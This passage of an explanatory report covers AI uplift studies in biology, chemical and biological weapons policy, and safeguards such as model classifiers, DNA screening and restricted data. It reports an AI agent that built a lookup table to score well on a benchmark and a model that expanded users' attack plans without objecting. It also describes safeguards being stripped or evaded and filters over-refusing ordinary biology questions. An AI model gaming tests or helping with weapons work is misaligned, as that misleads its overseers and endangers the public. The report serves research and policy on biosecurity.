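A month later the journal ran an editorial on the subject. *Six Hours, 40,000 Compounds, and Two Recent Publications on Dual Use* quotes the editorial's "urgent question" of how to keep science open while preventing misuse.

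Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues followed their 2022 demonstration with *AI in drug discovery* (2023), which compared their experience with that of other scientists who had built powerful technologies without understanding how people might misuse them. The paper also shared further details of the experiment. In 2022 the team had judged that some details should stay private, and less than a year later they were free to decide to say more.

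Another of their 2023 articles made ten recommendations, which Ekins lists in short form in his slides above the line "Self regulation, anyone?" Two of them bear on publication. One is that authors should disclose in their papers that the work has dual-use potential. Like the NeurIPS checklist, this adds a passage to a paper without removing anything. The other is to regulate software in industry and universities to "limit access to tools, knowledge and expertise". That could in principle cover papers, since scientists use them to spread knowledge, but the short form in the slides doesn't specify which results to withhold or who would enforce the rule.

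### Briefings and a working group

US officials reacted quickly. Ekins's slides list a meeting with the White House science office and the National Security Council in March 2022, the month the paper appeared. Lentzos told Scientific American that the research could be "a useful springboard for policy development". In June Ekins spoke in Paris to the Australia Group, an informal group of countries that coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency invited him in August, and the FBI called him at some point. In 2023 the State Department sponsored his trip to Brazil.

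These were the right people to tell, and few academic papers get this much attention. But the list contains only talks, invitations and conversations. Ekins does not report that any of the agencies proposed a rule afterwards, though he may not have known about everything they did.

In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested advanced models, asked for comments on AI models used in chemistry and biology. EBRC (2024), a consortium of engineering biology researchers, replied to questions about how to evaluate them. One question was whether red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful results from a model, would work on these specialised systems. Such tests could influence whether a developer releases a model, but they don't affect what the developer may say in a paper. The request came more than two years after the MegaSyn paper, when officials had many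 other reasons to worry about AI and weapons, so the paper was at most one cause of the request.

The international response came mainly from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention. It invited Ekins to a workshop on AI in chemistry in June 2022. Most of its larger steps came two or more years later. The AiXist Consortium (2025), a campaign group concerned with existential risk, sent the treaty's members a statement that listed an OPCW meeting with IBM, Google DeepMind and other organisations in April 2024 and a German government conference on AI and weapons of mass destruction that June. In October 2024, Morocco and the OPCW held a global conference on AI and the treaty in Rabat.

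The OPCW's scientific advisers then recommended a temporary working group on AI, which began work on January 1, 2025 (OPCW, 2025). The group had 15 experts and met formally three times that year. Its questions included what AI makes newly possible, what signs might reveal misuse, and how to govern the technology (OPCW, 2026). It also looked at how the OPCW itself could use AI, for example in training and in combining data from different sources. Judging by the titles, only one of the four subgroups, on prediction, synthesis and production, seems to have dealt directly with the kind of work MegaSyn does.

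The group's report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), appeared in March 2026, four years after the MegaSyn paper. Its recommendations do not bind researchers, companies or journals. The treaty forbids states from developing, making or using chemical weapons but has no general rule on what chemists may publish. The only known limits on publication in this episode are the cuts that the authors, Spiez and one journal made to one paper.

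## What have studies of AI help with biological weapons found?

The toxic-molecule demonstration did not show what a person could do with a model's output. Since 2023, researchers have tried to measure this for language models and biology. On computer-based tasks, models have helped beginners a great deal, and the best models answer practical virology questions better than most virologists. In the largest laboratory trial, models made no clear difference to how many beginners finished the work. Specialists disagree about which of these findings matters more, and developers have released several generations of models since that trial ended.

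### How an uplift study works

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources, usually the internet alone. To measure it, researchers recruit people with similar training and randomly assign them to use either the internet alone or the internet and one or more models. If people chose their own group, the keenest might pick the models, and researchers could mistake their effort for the models' help. Everyone attempts the same task, and graders score the results, preferably without knowing who had a model.

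Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they always use a substitute task, such as exam questions, a written plan, or laboratory work with harmless material that calls for similar skills. A model that helps with one of these may not help with another.

Uplift findings also depend on what a model is compared with. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) defines material uplift as what a model adds to other public tools, such as search engines and published research. Anthropic compares its models with the tools of 2023, when AI was much weaker. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares its open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, with other open-weight models. The same model could therefore provide a lot of uplift by Anthropic's standard and none by Reflection's, even if both companies measured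 correctly.

Small trials can also miss a real effect. Suppose 5% of people can finish a task with the internet alone, and a model doubles that to 10%. With 20 people in each group, researchers should expect one person to finish without the model and two to finish with it. If one volunteer fell ill, the difference could disappear. The trial's power, meaning its chance of detecting an effect of a given size, would be very low. If it produced a null result, meaning no statistically significant difference, researchers still could not tell whether the model helped.

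Reflection AI ran an even smaller trial. It gave ten people without a science background its own model, Beam, and ten others a rival model, Kimi K3, and asked them to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus in five hours. Nobody did laboratory work. The Kimi group's mean score was 6.6 and the Beam group's was 0.4, but one Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's points. Seventeen of the 20 people scored zero. Reflection concluded that neither model gives beginners material help. The zeros are some evidence for that, but the trial had no internet-only group, so it could not measure how much either model helped beyond the internet alone.

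### The first studies, 2023 and 2024

Soice and colleagues reported in 2023 that, in one of the first exercises, held in an MIT classroom, chatbots gave students without scientific training information that could be misused. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* points out that the exercise had no control group. It showed that chatbots would discuss the subject, but not that the students learned more than they would have from a search engine.

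Later that year, Gopal and colleagues tested an open-weight model and a copy they had retrained to remove its safeguards. The copy was cheap and easy to make, and it answered requests that the original usually refused. This was an important result about safeguards, but the study did not measure uplift because it, too, had no comparison group using only the internet.

In a 2024 red-team study from RAND, a US policy research organisation, Mouton, Lucas and Guest asked 36 people to play attackers and plan a biological attack in small teams. Some teams had one of two language models, and a control group had only the internet. Teams with one model did slightly worse than the control group and teams with the other did slightly better, but neither difference was significant. Even the plans made with a model had major flaws. The models sometimes refused to help, so the study could not show how much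 they would have helped without safeguards.

OpenAI's trial, also from 2024, was larger. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students with some training in biology, and gave about half of each group access to GPT-4. Graders marked their answers out of ten. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than experts without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41 points. OpenAI found no statistically significant effect, but with only about 25 people in each subgroup, the trial could easily have missed moderate uplift.

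### Better scores than the virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, consists of questions about laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong, written and checked by virologists. Each question offers four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect ones. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Experts get about 22% right on average, even though they are allowed to look things up.

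OpenAI's model o3 did better than 94% of the expert virologists on questions from their own specialities. This was the first of these results to sound alarming when summarized in one sentence, and newer models have done even better. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4% in 2026 on questions that include images. In November 2026, Reflection AI reported scores of up to 56.4% for open-weight models on text-only questions from a newer version of the test, where experts scored 21.1%. Reflection also tried 13 open-weight models on a related test about dangerous human pathogens, and all of them beat the experts' score.

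Other studies test whether AI agents, models that work through a task with software tools, can do part of a biologist's job. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents three such tasks, including writing code for laboratory robots and designing DNA that would evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Every agent beat the median expert on all three. In three follow-up experiments, a robot ran code written by an OpenAI model and assembled DNA correctly. Assembling DNA is only one step in a long process, but good code can replace manual skill at that step.

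### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether AI models help beginners in a wet lab, where people handle biological material. Earlier trials of this kind had involved ten people or fewer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report on 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, who took part between June and August 2025. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous questions switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

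The participants could attend 39 sessions of four hours each. They used a harmless virus to work on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers gave them goals, safety training and a stocked laboratory, but no instructions or teacher. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles.

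Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if the models made no difference, the group with models would still do at least this well by chance about three-quarters of the time.

However, nine finishers are too few to rule out uplift. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the work proved much harder than expected. At the actual success rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant nine or ten finishers with models instead of five. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

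Some of the other results were more favourable to the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The team also tracked 22 smaller steps, and at 21 of them more people succeeded in the group with models. When Hong and colleagues combined the five tasks in one analysis, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Its most useful finding is the upper limit, which makes a fivefold effect on a typical task look unlikely for models of that date.

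Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly concludes that AI probably had no large effect, though there were signs of modest help. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the study but had no authority over its design.

### Beginners at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports how the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio tested beginners on biology tasks that required no laboratory. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI models. Another 47, with science or engineering backgrounds, did longer coding and design tasks, each with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

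The headline result is that beginners with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure seems to be an odds ratio, since the paper labels the interval that way. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is closer to three and a half times. The effect is still large and much clearer than any result from Active Site's laboratory. It varied a lot between tests, as these mean scores show.

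| Test | Internet alone | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| DNA design task | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Beginners using models also beat experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. But the experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so these results do not show that the models gave beginners the expertise of virologists.

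The exception is the long virology task in the last row of the table, where the models made no measurable difference. Everyone doing this task received the published paper that described the underlying method. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this was the reason, because participants no longer had to find the crucial source. If so, much of what models offer beginners is help in finding the right information. But this task is weak evidence for a general conclusion, because the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

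On most tests, the best model working alone did better than beginners who had models to help them. Many participants double-checked or second-guessed good answers. Of the people with models, 89.6% gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, though that figure includes anyone who did not mention the subject.

### Biologists writing a plan

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview with people who had more training: biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise. They had 16 hours to write a complete plan for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Graders used a 96-point scoring guide that included 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

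The biologists who used the model earned 64% of the available marks on average, and those with only the internet earned 37%. The difference was statistically significant, although the groups had just 12 and six members. Plans made with the model still contained 4.3 critical failures on average. Anthropic had decided beforehand that fewer than 1.8 would be notable. No participant produced a complete plan, and the company warned that even a perfect plan would be much easier to write than to carry out.

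The comparison with older models is harder to interpret. People using Claude Opus 4.6 made 6.6 critical failures on average, while those using its predecessor, Opus 4.5, made 5.6. Anthropic notes that the groups worked under different conditions, including different numbers of days. Each group also had only about ten people, so the newer model could have looked worse by chance.

In a separate trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to draw up plans for a catastrophic biological attack. Graders found no plan that both relied heavily on the model and was likely to work. In several cases the model elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without objecting to it.

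### Why did models help less in the laboratory?

A difference in scoring partly explains the gap between the results of the two recent studies of beginners. Scale AI and SecureBio averaged results over many separate questions, so help with any question raised the score. Active Site's main measure counted only people who completed three tasks. About 69% of those with models grew cells, but only 12 of the 77 assembled the right DNA, so no more than 12 could complete all three tasks, however much the models helped with cells. A difference in the quality of the AI cannot explain the gap, because both studies used much the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

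Bad advice explains another part. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on the DNA task, especially the step of choosing which pieces to join and how. People do this step entirely at a computer, so it should have been easy for a language model.

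The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who ordered materials as having chosen correctly. But many had also ordered extra pieces, and their notebooks showed that 27 people used the wrong pieces. Four others used the right pieces with the wrong method. That left 29 people whose choices could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

That makes the hands-on work look easier. Twelve successes out of 56 would be 21%, which suggests that most beginners failed at the bench, but the rate among the 29 who chose well is 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as an upper limit, since people who chose badly might have failed at the bench anyway. Those who chose well were also probably more careful in general. Even so, some failures that looked like poor lab technique began with a wrong answer on a screen.

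The reanalysis also makes the 2025 trial less reassuring about current models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly worded questions better. They think future trials could find more uplift. This prediction is reasonable, but it is based on checks of the models' answers, which beginners would still have to act on in a laboratory. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials with more capable models.

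The participants may also have used the models poorly. In Active Site's trial, 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what is wrong with a dish of cells. More practice might help, but participants who used the models more were not measurably better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped them.

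### How much protection is tacit knowledge?

Some of the difficulty was physical, and the field's longest-running dispute is about this. Tacit knowledge is skill that people acquire through practice and find hard to write down, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. If making a weapon requires a lot of it, a chatbot's written explanations can give only limited help. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's remark that past weapons programmes repeatedly failed at things that looked possible in theory supports this view. So does a finding from Active Site's trial, in which both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that videos may teach manual technique better than text does.

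Anthropic has argued that sufficiently advanced models could supply some of this knowledge. When an unfamiliar procedure goes wrong, a model can suggest what to try next based on the specific problem, which a web page cannot do.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, object to the term "tacit knowledge" because it covers skills that differ greatly in difficulty. All three work at SecureBio, and Mak also worked on the reanalysis. They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Following a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months. Adapting a procedure to new conditions or diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented can take years. They contend that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills.

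Jia and colleagues argue that these skills are common, citing the roughly 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that US universities awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students, some still at school, who enter an international competition in engineering biology each year. But most of those people had teachers as well as a working laboratory. Active Site's participants had a laboratory but no teacher, and nine out of 153 finished in eight weeks. An attacker would also have to obtain the materials and set up the equipment, which the participants did not have to do.

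The trial also partly supports Jia and colleagues. Its organisers expected cell culture to be hard because it relies so much on practice, yet more than half of the participants who had only the internet succeeded. Assembling DNA was harder, and the reanalysis traced many of the failures to choices people made before starting the lab work. Tacit knowledge looks like a weaker barrier to routine work than many experts had assumed. The central question is whether an attacker would need more than routine skills, and it is difficult to settle in public because a convincing answer would have to describe the attack.

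### Whom should researchers test?

Trials with beginners address the fear that AI will greatly increase the number of people who could attempt an attack, but people with some training may be closer to succeeding. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners because they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. Specialists may mainly gain speed and help with troubleshooting.

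There is little evidence on whether AI helps experts or novices more. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, experts gained more than students, but the trial was too small for the difference to be strong evidence. Several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic thought it helped most in areas they knew least about. One of them warned that people are also worse at spotting errors outside their own field, so the model may have seemed more helpful there than it was.

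Laboratory trials with experts would help, but they are harder to run. In an article for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, a researcher who co-wrote Active Site's trial paper says that expert teams are difficult to recruit, the work needs closer oversight, and success is hard to define when the aim is to design something new. The researcher wants pilots of such studies to start now.

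Anthropic already assesses its own models separately for the two kinds of user. A model crosses the first threshold if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the second if it could replace the rare experts needed to make a new and more destructive one. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 put the model above the first threshold and below the second, "with some uncertainty". Anthropic had already called the second judgement much less clear for the earlier Mythos 5 than for previous models. These judgements determine which safeguards the company applies. Active Site's result concerned older models, so the judgements do not contradict it.

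### Do benchmarks measure risk?

Developers used to rule out danger with benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), reasoning that a model that scored below experts presumably could not replace one. As METR explains, this reasoning no longer worked once models outscored the experts. But a high score does not establish that anyone could use the model to do harm. The best evidence for this is Active Site's trial, in which models that had done very well on virology questions had no clear effect on the main laboratory outcome.

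One possible reason, according to Hong and colleagues, is that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language and include the relevant facts. A beginner has to notice that something is wrong, describe it and judge whether the model's answer makes sense. Benchmarks could therefore overstate how much a model helps a beginner while still being a fair guide to how much it helps a trained biologist.

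Trials can also underestimate how much a model helps. METR notes that a trial measures a model together with people's ability to use it, and that many participants may be slow to learn how. Outside developers may also need months to build tools that make a model more useful, and an eight-week trial would miss much of that improvement.

Comparisons between models raise a different problem, because each developer can cite the others' models as a reason to rate its own model's risk as limited. Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as limited partly because other open-weight models could already do similar things. GPT-2's staged release had the same weakness, but here it affects a whole industry.

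Before Active Site published its results, biologists and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting) predicted that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the group with AI models would complete the core tasks. Both figures were too high. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that respondents' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they learned the results and saw each other's forecasts. They also thought that if a future trial found fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be only about twice as likely.

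### A series without a date

GPT-2 and the toxic molecules each became public in a single news story. The uplift studies have appeared one by one since 2023, and specialists have usually had time to dispute each result before the next was published. Because the studies are neither sudden nor rare, they are closer to an indicator than to a focusing event.

The uplift studies make a poor indicator, though, because they differ in their models, participants, tasks and comparisons. A count of Ebola cases, by contrast, measures the same thing every week, so officials can follow it. The 94% for o3 is the share of experts it beat, the 4.16 is a ratio of odds, the 5.2% is a completion rate and the 0.64 is a fraction of marks, so they can't be plotted on one graph. Supporters and opponents of a rule can each cite a respectable study. The Virology Capabilities Test comes closest to a repeated measurement,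 and its scores have risen steeply, but specialists disagree about whether those scores measure risk.

Another difficulty is that laboratory work is slow. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and developers launched four leading models while it was running. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, many users had already replaced the models it tested. METR proposes running a new trial about every six months, which would at least let officials compare results over time.

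The published studies also contain little that a publication rule would remove. Zhang and colleagues left out operational details, but argued that hiding the overall result would make it harder to prepare safeguards. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts considered the risks of publishing before giving Active Site permission. The specialists who wrote the scoring guide for Reflection's trial omitted several key items in case the guide could help an attacker. These precautions were all voluntary. Banning the papers would have left the models they describe available.

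## What was restricted instead of publication?

The alarm about AI and biology led to restrictions, mostly on things other than papers. AI companies limited what their models would answer. The US government tried to tighten checks on synthetic DNA orders, and in 2026 it forced one company to withdraw two models. A few scientists left data out of a model or made people apply to see it. Almost all of these measures still allowed researchers to publish alarming results.

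### Filters on the companies' own models

In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, although it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. It said that it preferred to test and improve the protections before they became necessary, and that it might remove them if the model turned out to be less capable than it feared.

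Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block a narrow range of information about weapons of mass destruction. It also introduced more than 100 security measures to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights and running it without the classifiers. For example, two people must authorise access to the weights. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave its systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy such a large file and would be more likely to be caught.

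The classifiers are meant to stop a model from guiding someone through a long series of steps towards a weapon. They are not meant to hide single facts that anyone can look up, such as Anthropic's example of the chemical formula for sarin, a nerve agent. The protections therefore leave the published literature unrestricted and are meant to stop the model from adding to it.

In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks online, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. A model reaches that level if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could, and called the decision precautionary. It used the same reasoning for GPT-5.

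Neither company waited for conclusive results from the uplift studies. A company can be cautious about its own product because it can loosen a filter the following month if the filter proves unnecessary, but a scientist who withholds a paper may lose credit for the discovery to someone else.

Both sets of safeguards remain in place. OpenAI rated its November 2026 models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, "High" for biology and chemistry, according to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Mowshowitz doubts that they belong in the next category, "Critical", but isn't confident of this. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that every version of Astra with full safeguards refused all the requests in a test about evading DNA screening. An early version with the outer filters switched off refused only 2.1% of them. After SecureBio reported this,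 OpenAI supplied a version that refused them all even without the filters.

Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lists this among the commitments that do not depend on what competitors do. However, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls the whole framework voluntary, and the company revises it often. The July 2026 version was the ninth since September 2023 and the fifth that year. An earlier version committed Anthropic to keeping its models' risks acceptable whatever other developers did. The current version separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says Anthropic cannot promise to follow those recommendations unilaterally.

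The filters have also got in the way of honest users. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it diverted almost all biology questions to an older, weaker model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company rewrote its classifiers' rules in August and reduced these diversions by about 85%. Ordinary questions about symptoms and lab results now usually get through, but the safeguards still cover dual-use work in virology and toxicology.

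Some users have got past the controls. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases, found since the previous December, in which people had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes the company's conclusion that the cases involved "state actors of concern who routinely evade our access controls". Anthropic did not take the cases as a sign that an attack was imminent.

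Scientists with a legitimate need can apply for more access. Anthropic offers one underlying model in two versions. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable is for everyone, while organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply to use Mythos, which has fewer safeguards. OpenAI has a separate model for the life sciences, and its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists "trust-based access" among the model's safeguards.

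None of this limits what a biologist may write. Someone whose question Fable 5 refuses can still do the work without it, though perhaps more slowly, and publish the result. The rule about publication in Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish more, by putting regular reports on its models' risks online with some sensitive details removed.

### Checks on DNA orders

A laboratory that needs a gene usually orders it from a company that makes DNA. In synthesis screening, the company compares the order with a list of dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is before shipping. This check happens when a digital design is about to become physical material, so it can work whether the customer got the idea from a chatbot, a design tool or a journal.

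Worry about AI helped to bring about the US rules on screening DNA orders. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, told the White House science office to write a screening framework, which it issued in April 2024. Agencies that fund life-science research were supposed to require, as a condition of funding, that grant holders buy DNA only from suppliers that screened orders. Suppliers would check every order of at least 200 nucleotides, the letters of DNA, and from October 2026 every order of at least 50.

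President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That May he signed an order on biological research that gave the science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. Under the new order, people who broke the rules could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. The office missed the deadline, so grant holders had only the existing framework, which the government intended to change.

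The 2024 framework was still used as a benchmark in June 2026, when *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reported a test of four screening programs on short fragments of genes for harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. Two programs reliably recognised fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, which is better than the framework specifies, and the other two improved after an upgrade.

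The software therefore seems to be ahead of the rules. Many large suppliers agreed among themselves to screen orders long before the framework existed, and their voluntary screening probably still does more than the government's framework. A grant condition has little effect on a supplier without federally funded customers or a buyer who pays with private money.

Screening can also make publication safer. If it works, someone who finds a dangerous sequence in a paper will struggle to get the DNA made. This gives biosecurity specialists a reason to focus on DNA suppliers, who are fewer than the world's biologists and easier to check.

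### A toxin paper with restricted data

Screening programs look for similarities, but AI can redesign a protein so that its sequence looks different while the protein may still do the same thing. Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft investigated this weakness with colleagues from screening developers, DNA suppliers and other organisations, and published the results in Science in October 2025. They generated more than 70,000 redesigned versions of 72 toxins and other harmful proteins on a computer, and screening programs missed many of them. The team warned suppliers and software developers long before the paper came out, and the developers worked on a patch. Afterwards the programs caught, on average, about 97% of the versions most likely to still work. As with the molecules that MegaSyn proposed in 2022, nobody made the redesigned toxins, so their real toxicity is unknown.

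The paper describes the weakness, the test and the repair, but leaves out the redesigned sequences and some of the code. These were given to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation. Researchers who want the material must tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and how they plan to use it. Specialists review each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement on how they will use what they receive. IBBIS sorts the material by how dangerous it is, so an applicant may receive only part of it. It can also release items that no longer pose a risk. Microsoft provided money to keep the system running.

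This arrangement is the closest the field has come to a working control on publication. A leading journal agreed to publish a scientific result with part of it withheld, and an outside body now decides who may see that part. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had refused to share its molecules with anyone, which was safer but meant that nobody could check the work or use the list to improve defences. The 2011 dispute over bird flu papers had shown why an outside body is useful. One difficulty then was that nobody had a practical way to give the missing details only to scientists who needed them.

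The control was easier to adopt because the authors wanted it, they could separate the dangerous part from the paper's argument, and screening developers had a repair ready before the public heard of the problem. A paper whose whole contribution is a dangerous method would be much harder to divide. The authors used design software that anyone can download, so a specialist could probably produce similar sequences without applying to IBBIS. Restricting the data still saves the screeners time and denies less skilled people a finished list, as withholding MegaSyn's molecules did.

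But the arrangement is voluntary and covers only one paper. IBBIS can refuse an applicant, and a user who breaks the agreement may face consequences under it. Neither IBBIS nor Science can require other authors to deposit their data or other journals to insist on it.

### Leaving viruses out of Evo 2

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, and its partners removed the risky data before they trained Evo 2, a model that can read and write DNA sequences. They trained it on about nine trillion nucleotides from all kinds of life but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes people, other animals and plants. They released the model in February 2025 and published the weights, the code and the training data.

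Here the restriction made models easier to publish, because developers have less reason to withhold a model that contains little information about human viruses. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, notes that developers sometimes justify open release this way.

AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that leaving data out of protein models' training weakened them in the intended area while mostly preserving their other abilities. But the effect did not necessarily last through fine-tuning. The omitted viral data is in public databases, so someone with the skill and computing power to retrain an open model can try to add it back. That is still harder than disabling a classifier, which on an open-weight model may only require deleting it.

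Evo 2's developers were also more careful than many others. According to Bettelheim and Owens, researchers at several universities have warned that developers often release new biological models without even basic safety assessments. No general rule requires developers to carry out these assessments or to leave anything out.

### Can a coding agent rebuild a tool from its paper?

Developers worried about misuse can also publish a paper on a biological design tool but keep the tool private. How much this achieves depends on how hard the tool is to rebuild from the paper. Until recently it was very hard. When academics rebuilt AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, the work took dozens of people.

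Coding agents, which are AI models that write software, may have changed this. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black write in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that specialists used to divide the risks between two kinds of AI. Language models would give beginners knowledge they lacked, and biological models would let experts do things they previously couldn't. Coding agents blur this division because a language model can now help someone modify or build a biological model.

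In October 2026 AISI and SecureBio published a direct test of this. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to rebuild three tools. Two are public: ProteinMPNN, which proposes a protein sequence that will fold into a given shape, and RFdiffusion3, which generates new protein structures. The third designs molecules, and its developers have described it in a paper but never released it. *ReproBAIT* does not name it, for commercial reasons.

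Muthupandiyan and colleagues tested four agents, based on Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8. Each agent tried to rebuild each tool six times, three times with only the abstract of the tool's paper and three times with the full text and any supplements, for a total of 72 attempts. In each attempt, the agent worked for up to 12 hours with one graphics chip and no internet connection. The researchers then scored what it had built on one main function, as a percentage of the original tool's score.

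| Tool | Average score from the abstract | Average score from the full paper | Average cost of an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased molecule designer | 100.9% | 99.8% | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN | 84.5% | 92.2% | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3 | No clear success | No clear success | $31.24 |

Given the full ProteinMPNN paper, Claude Opus 5 averaged 109.5%. The original training code reached 89% when Muthupandiyan and colleagues ran it for the same 12 hours on the same kind of chip. This does not necessarily make the agent's version a better tool, because the agents knew which score counted and worked to raise it, whereas the original developers had broader aims.

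None of the models succeeded with RFdiffusion3, the most complicated of the three. GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to match it, with average scores of about 100%, but it had built a lookup table of known protein structures instead of a program that designs new ones. Claude Opus 5 reached 60% in its best attempt, but its designs lacked a kind of structure that is common in natural proteins. Kimi K3 scored zero every time. Twelve hours may have been too short for anyone, since the original training code also scored zero in that time.

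The result for the unreleased tool matters most for publication, but the 100% score is less impressive than it sounds. It was the share of proposed molecules that obeyed the basic rules of chemistry. Most of the molecules were also new, and few were duplicates, so the agents had not found a trivial way to score well. But the test did not measure whether the molecules would do anything useful, and it left out some of the tool's other functions. The part the agents rebuilt was probably fairly easy.

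The agents may also have recalled some of what they needed, since a language model trained on text about ProteinMPNN could supply details missing from the abstract. Another model checked the agents' work and found signs of recall in 17 of the 24 attempts at ProteinMPNN, but in only three of the 24 at the unreleased tool. Recall therefore explains less of the result for the unreleased tool.

Even so, the test counts against partial publication. Agents with only an abstract did almost as well as agents with the full paper on the two tools they could rebuild. If that holds more widely, cutting the methods section would barely delay someone copying the work, and authors would have to withhold the announcement itself to make much difference. This supports von Csefalvay's view that a specialist could repurpose a drug-design model quickly and cheaply. A person using an agent might now need less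 expertise, although someone still has to set up the task and judge the result.

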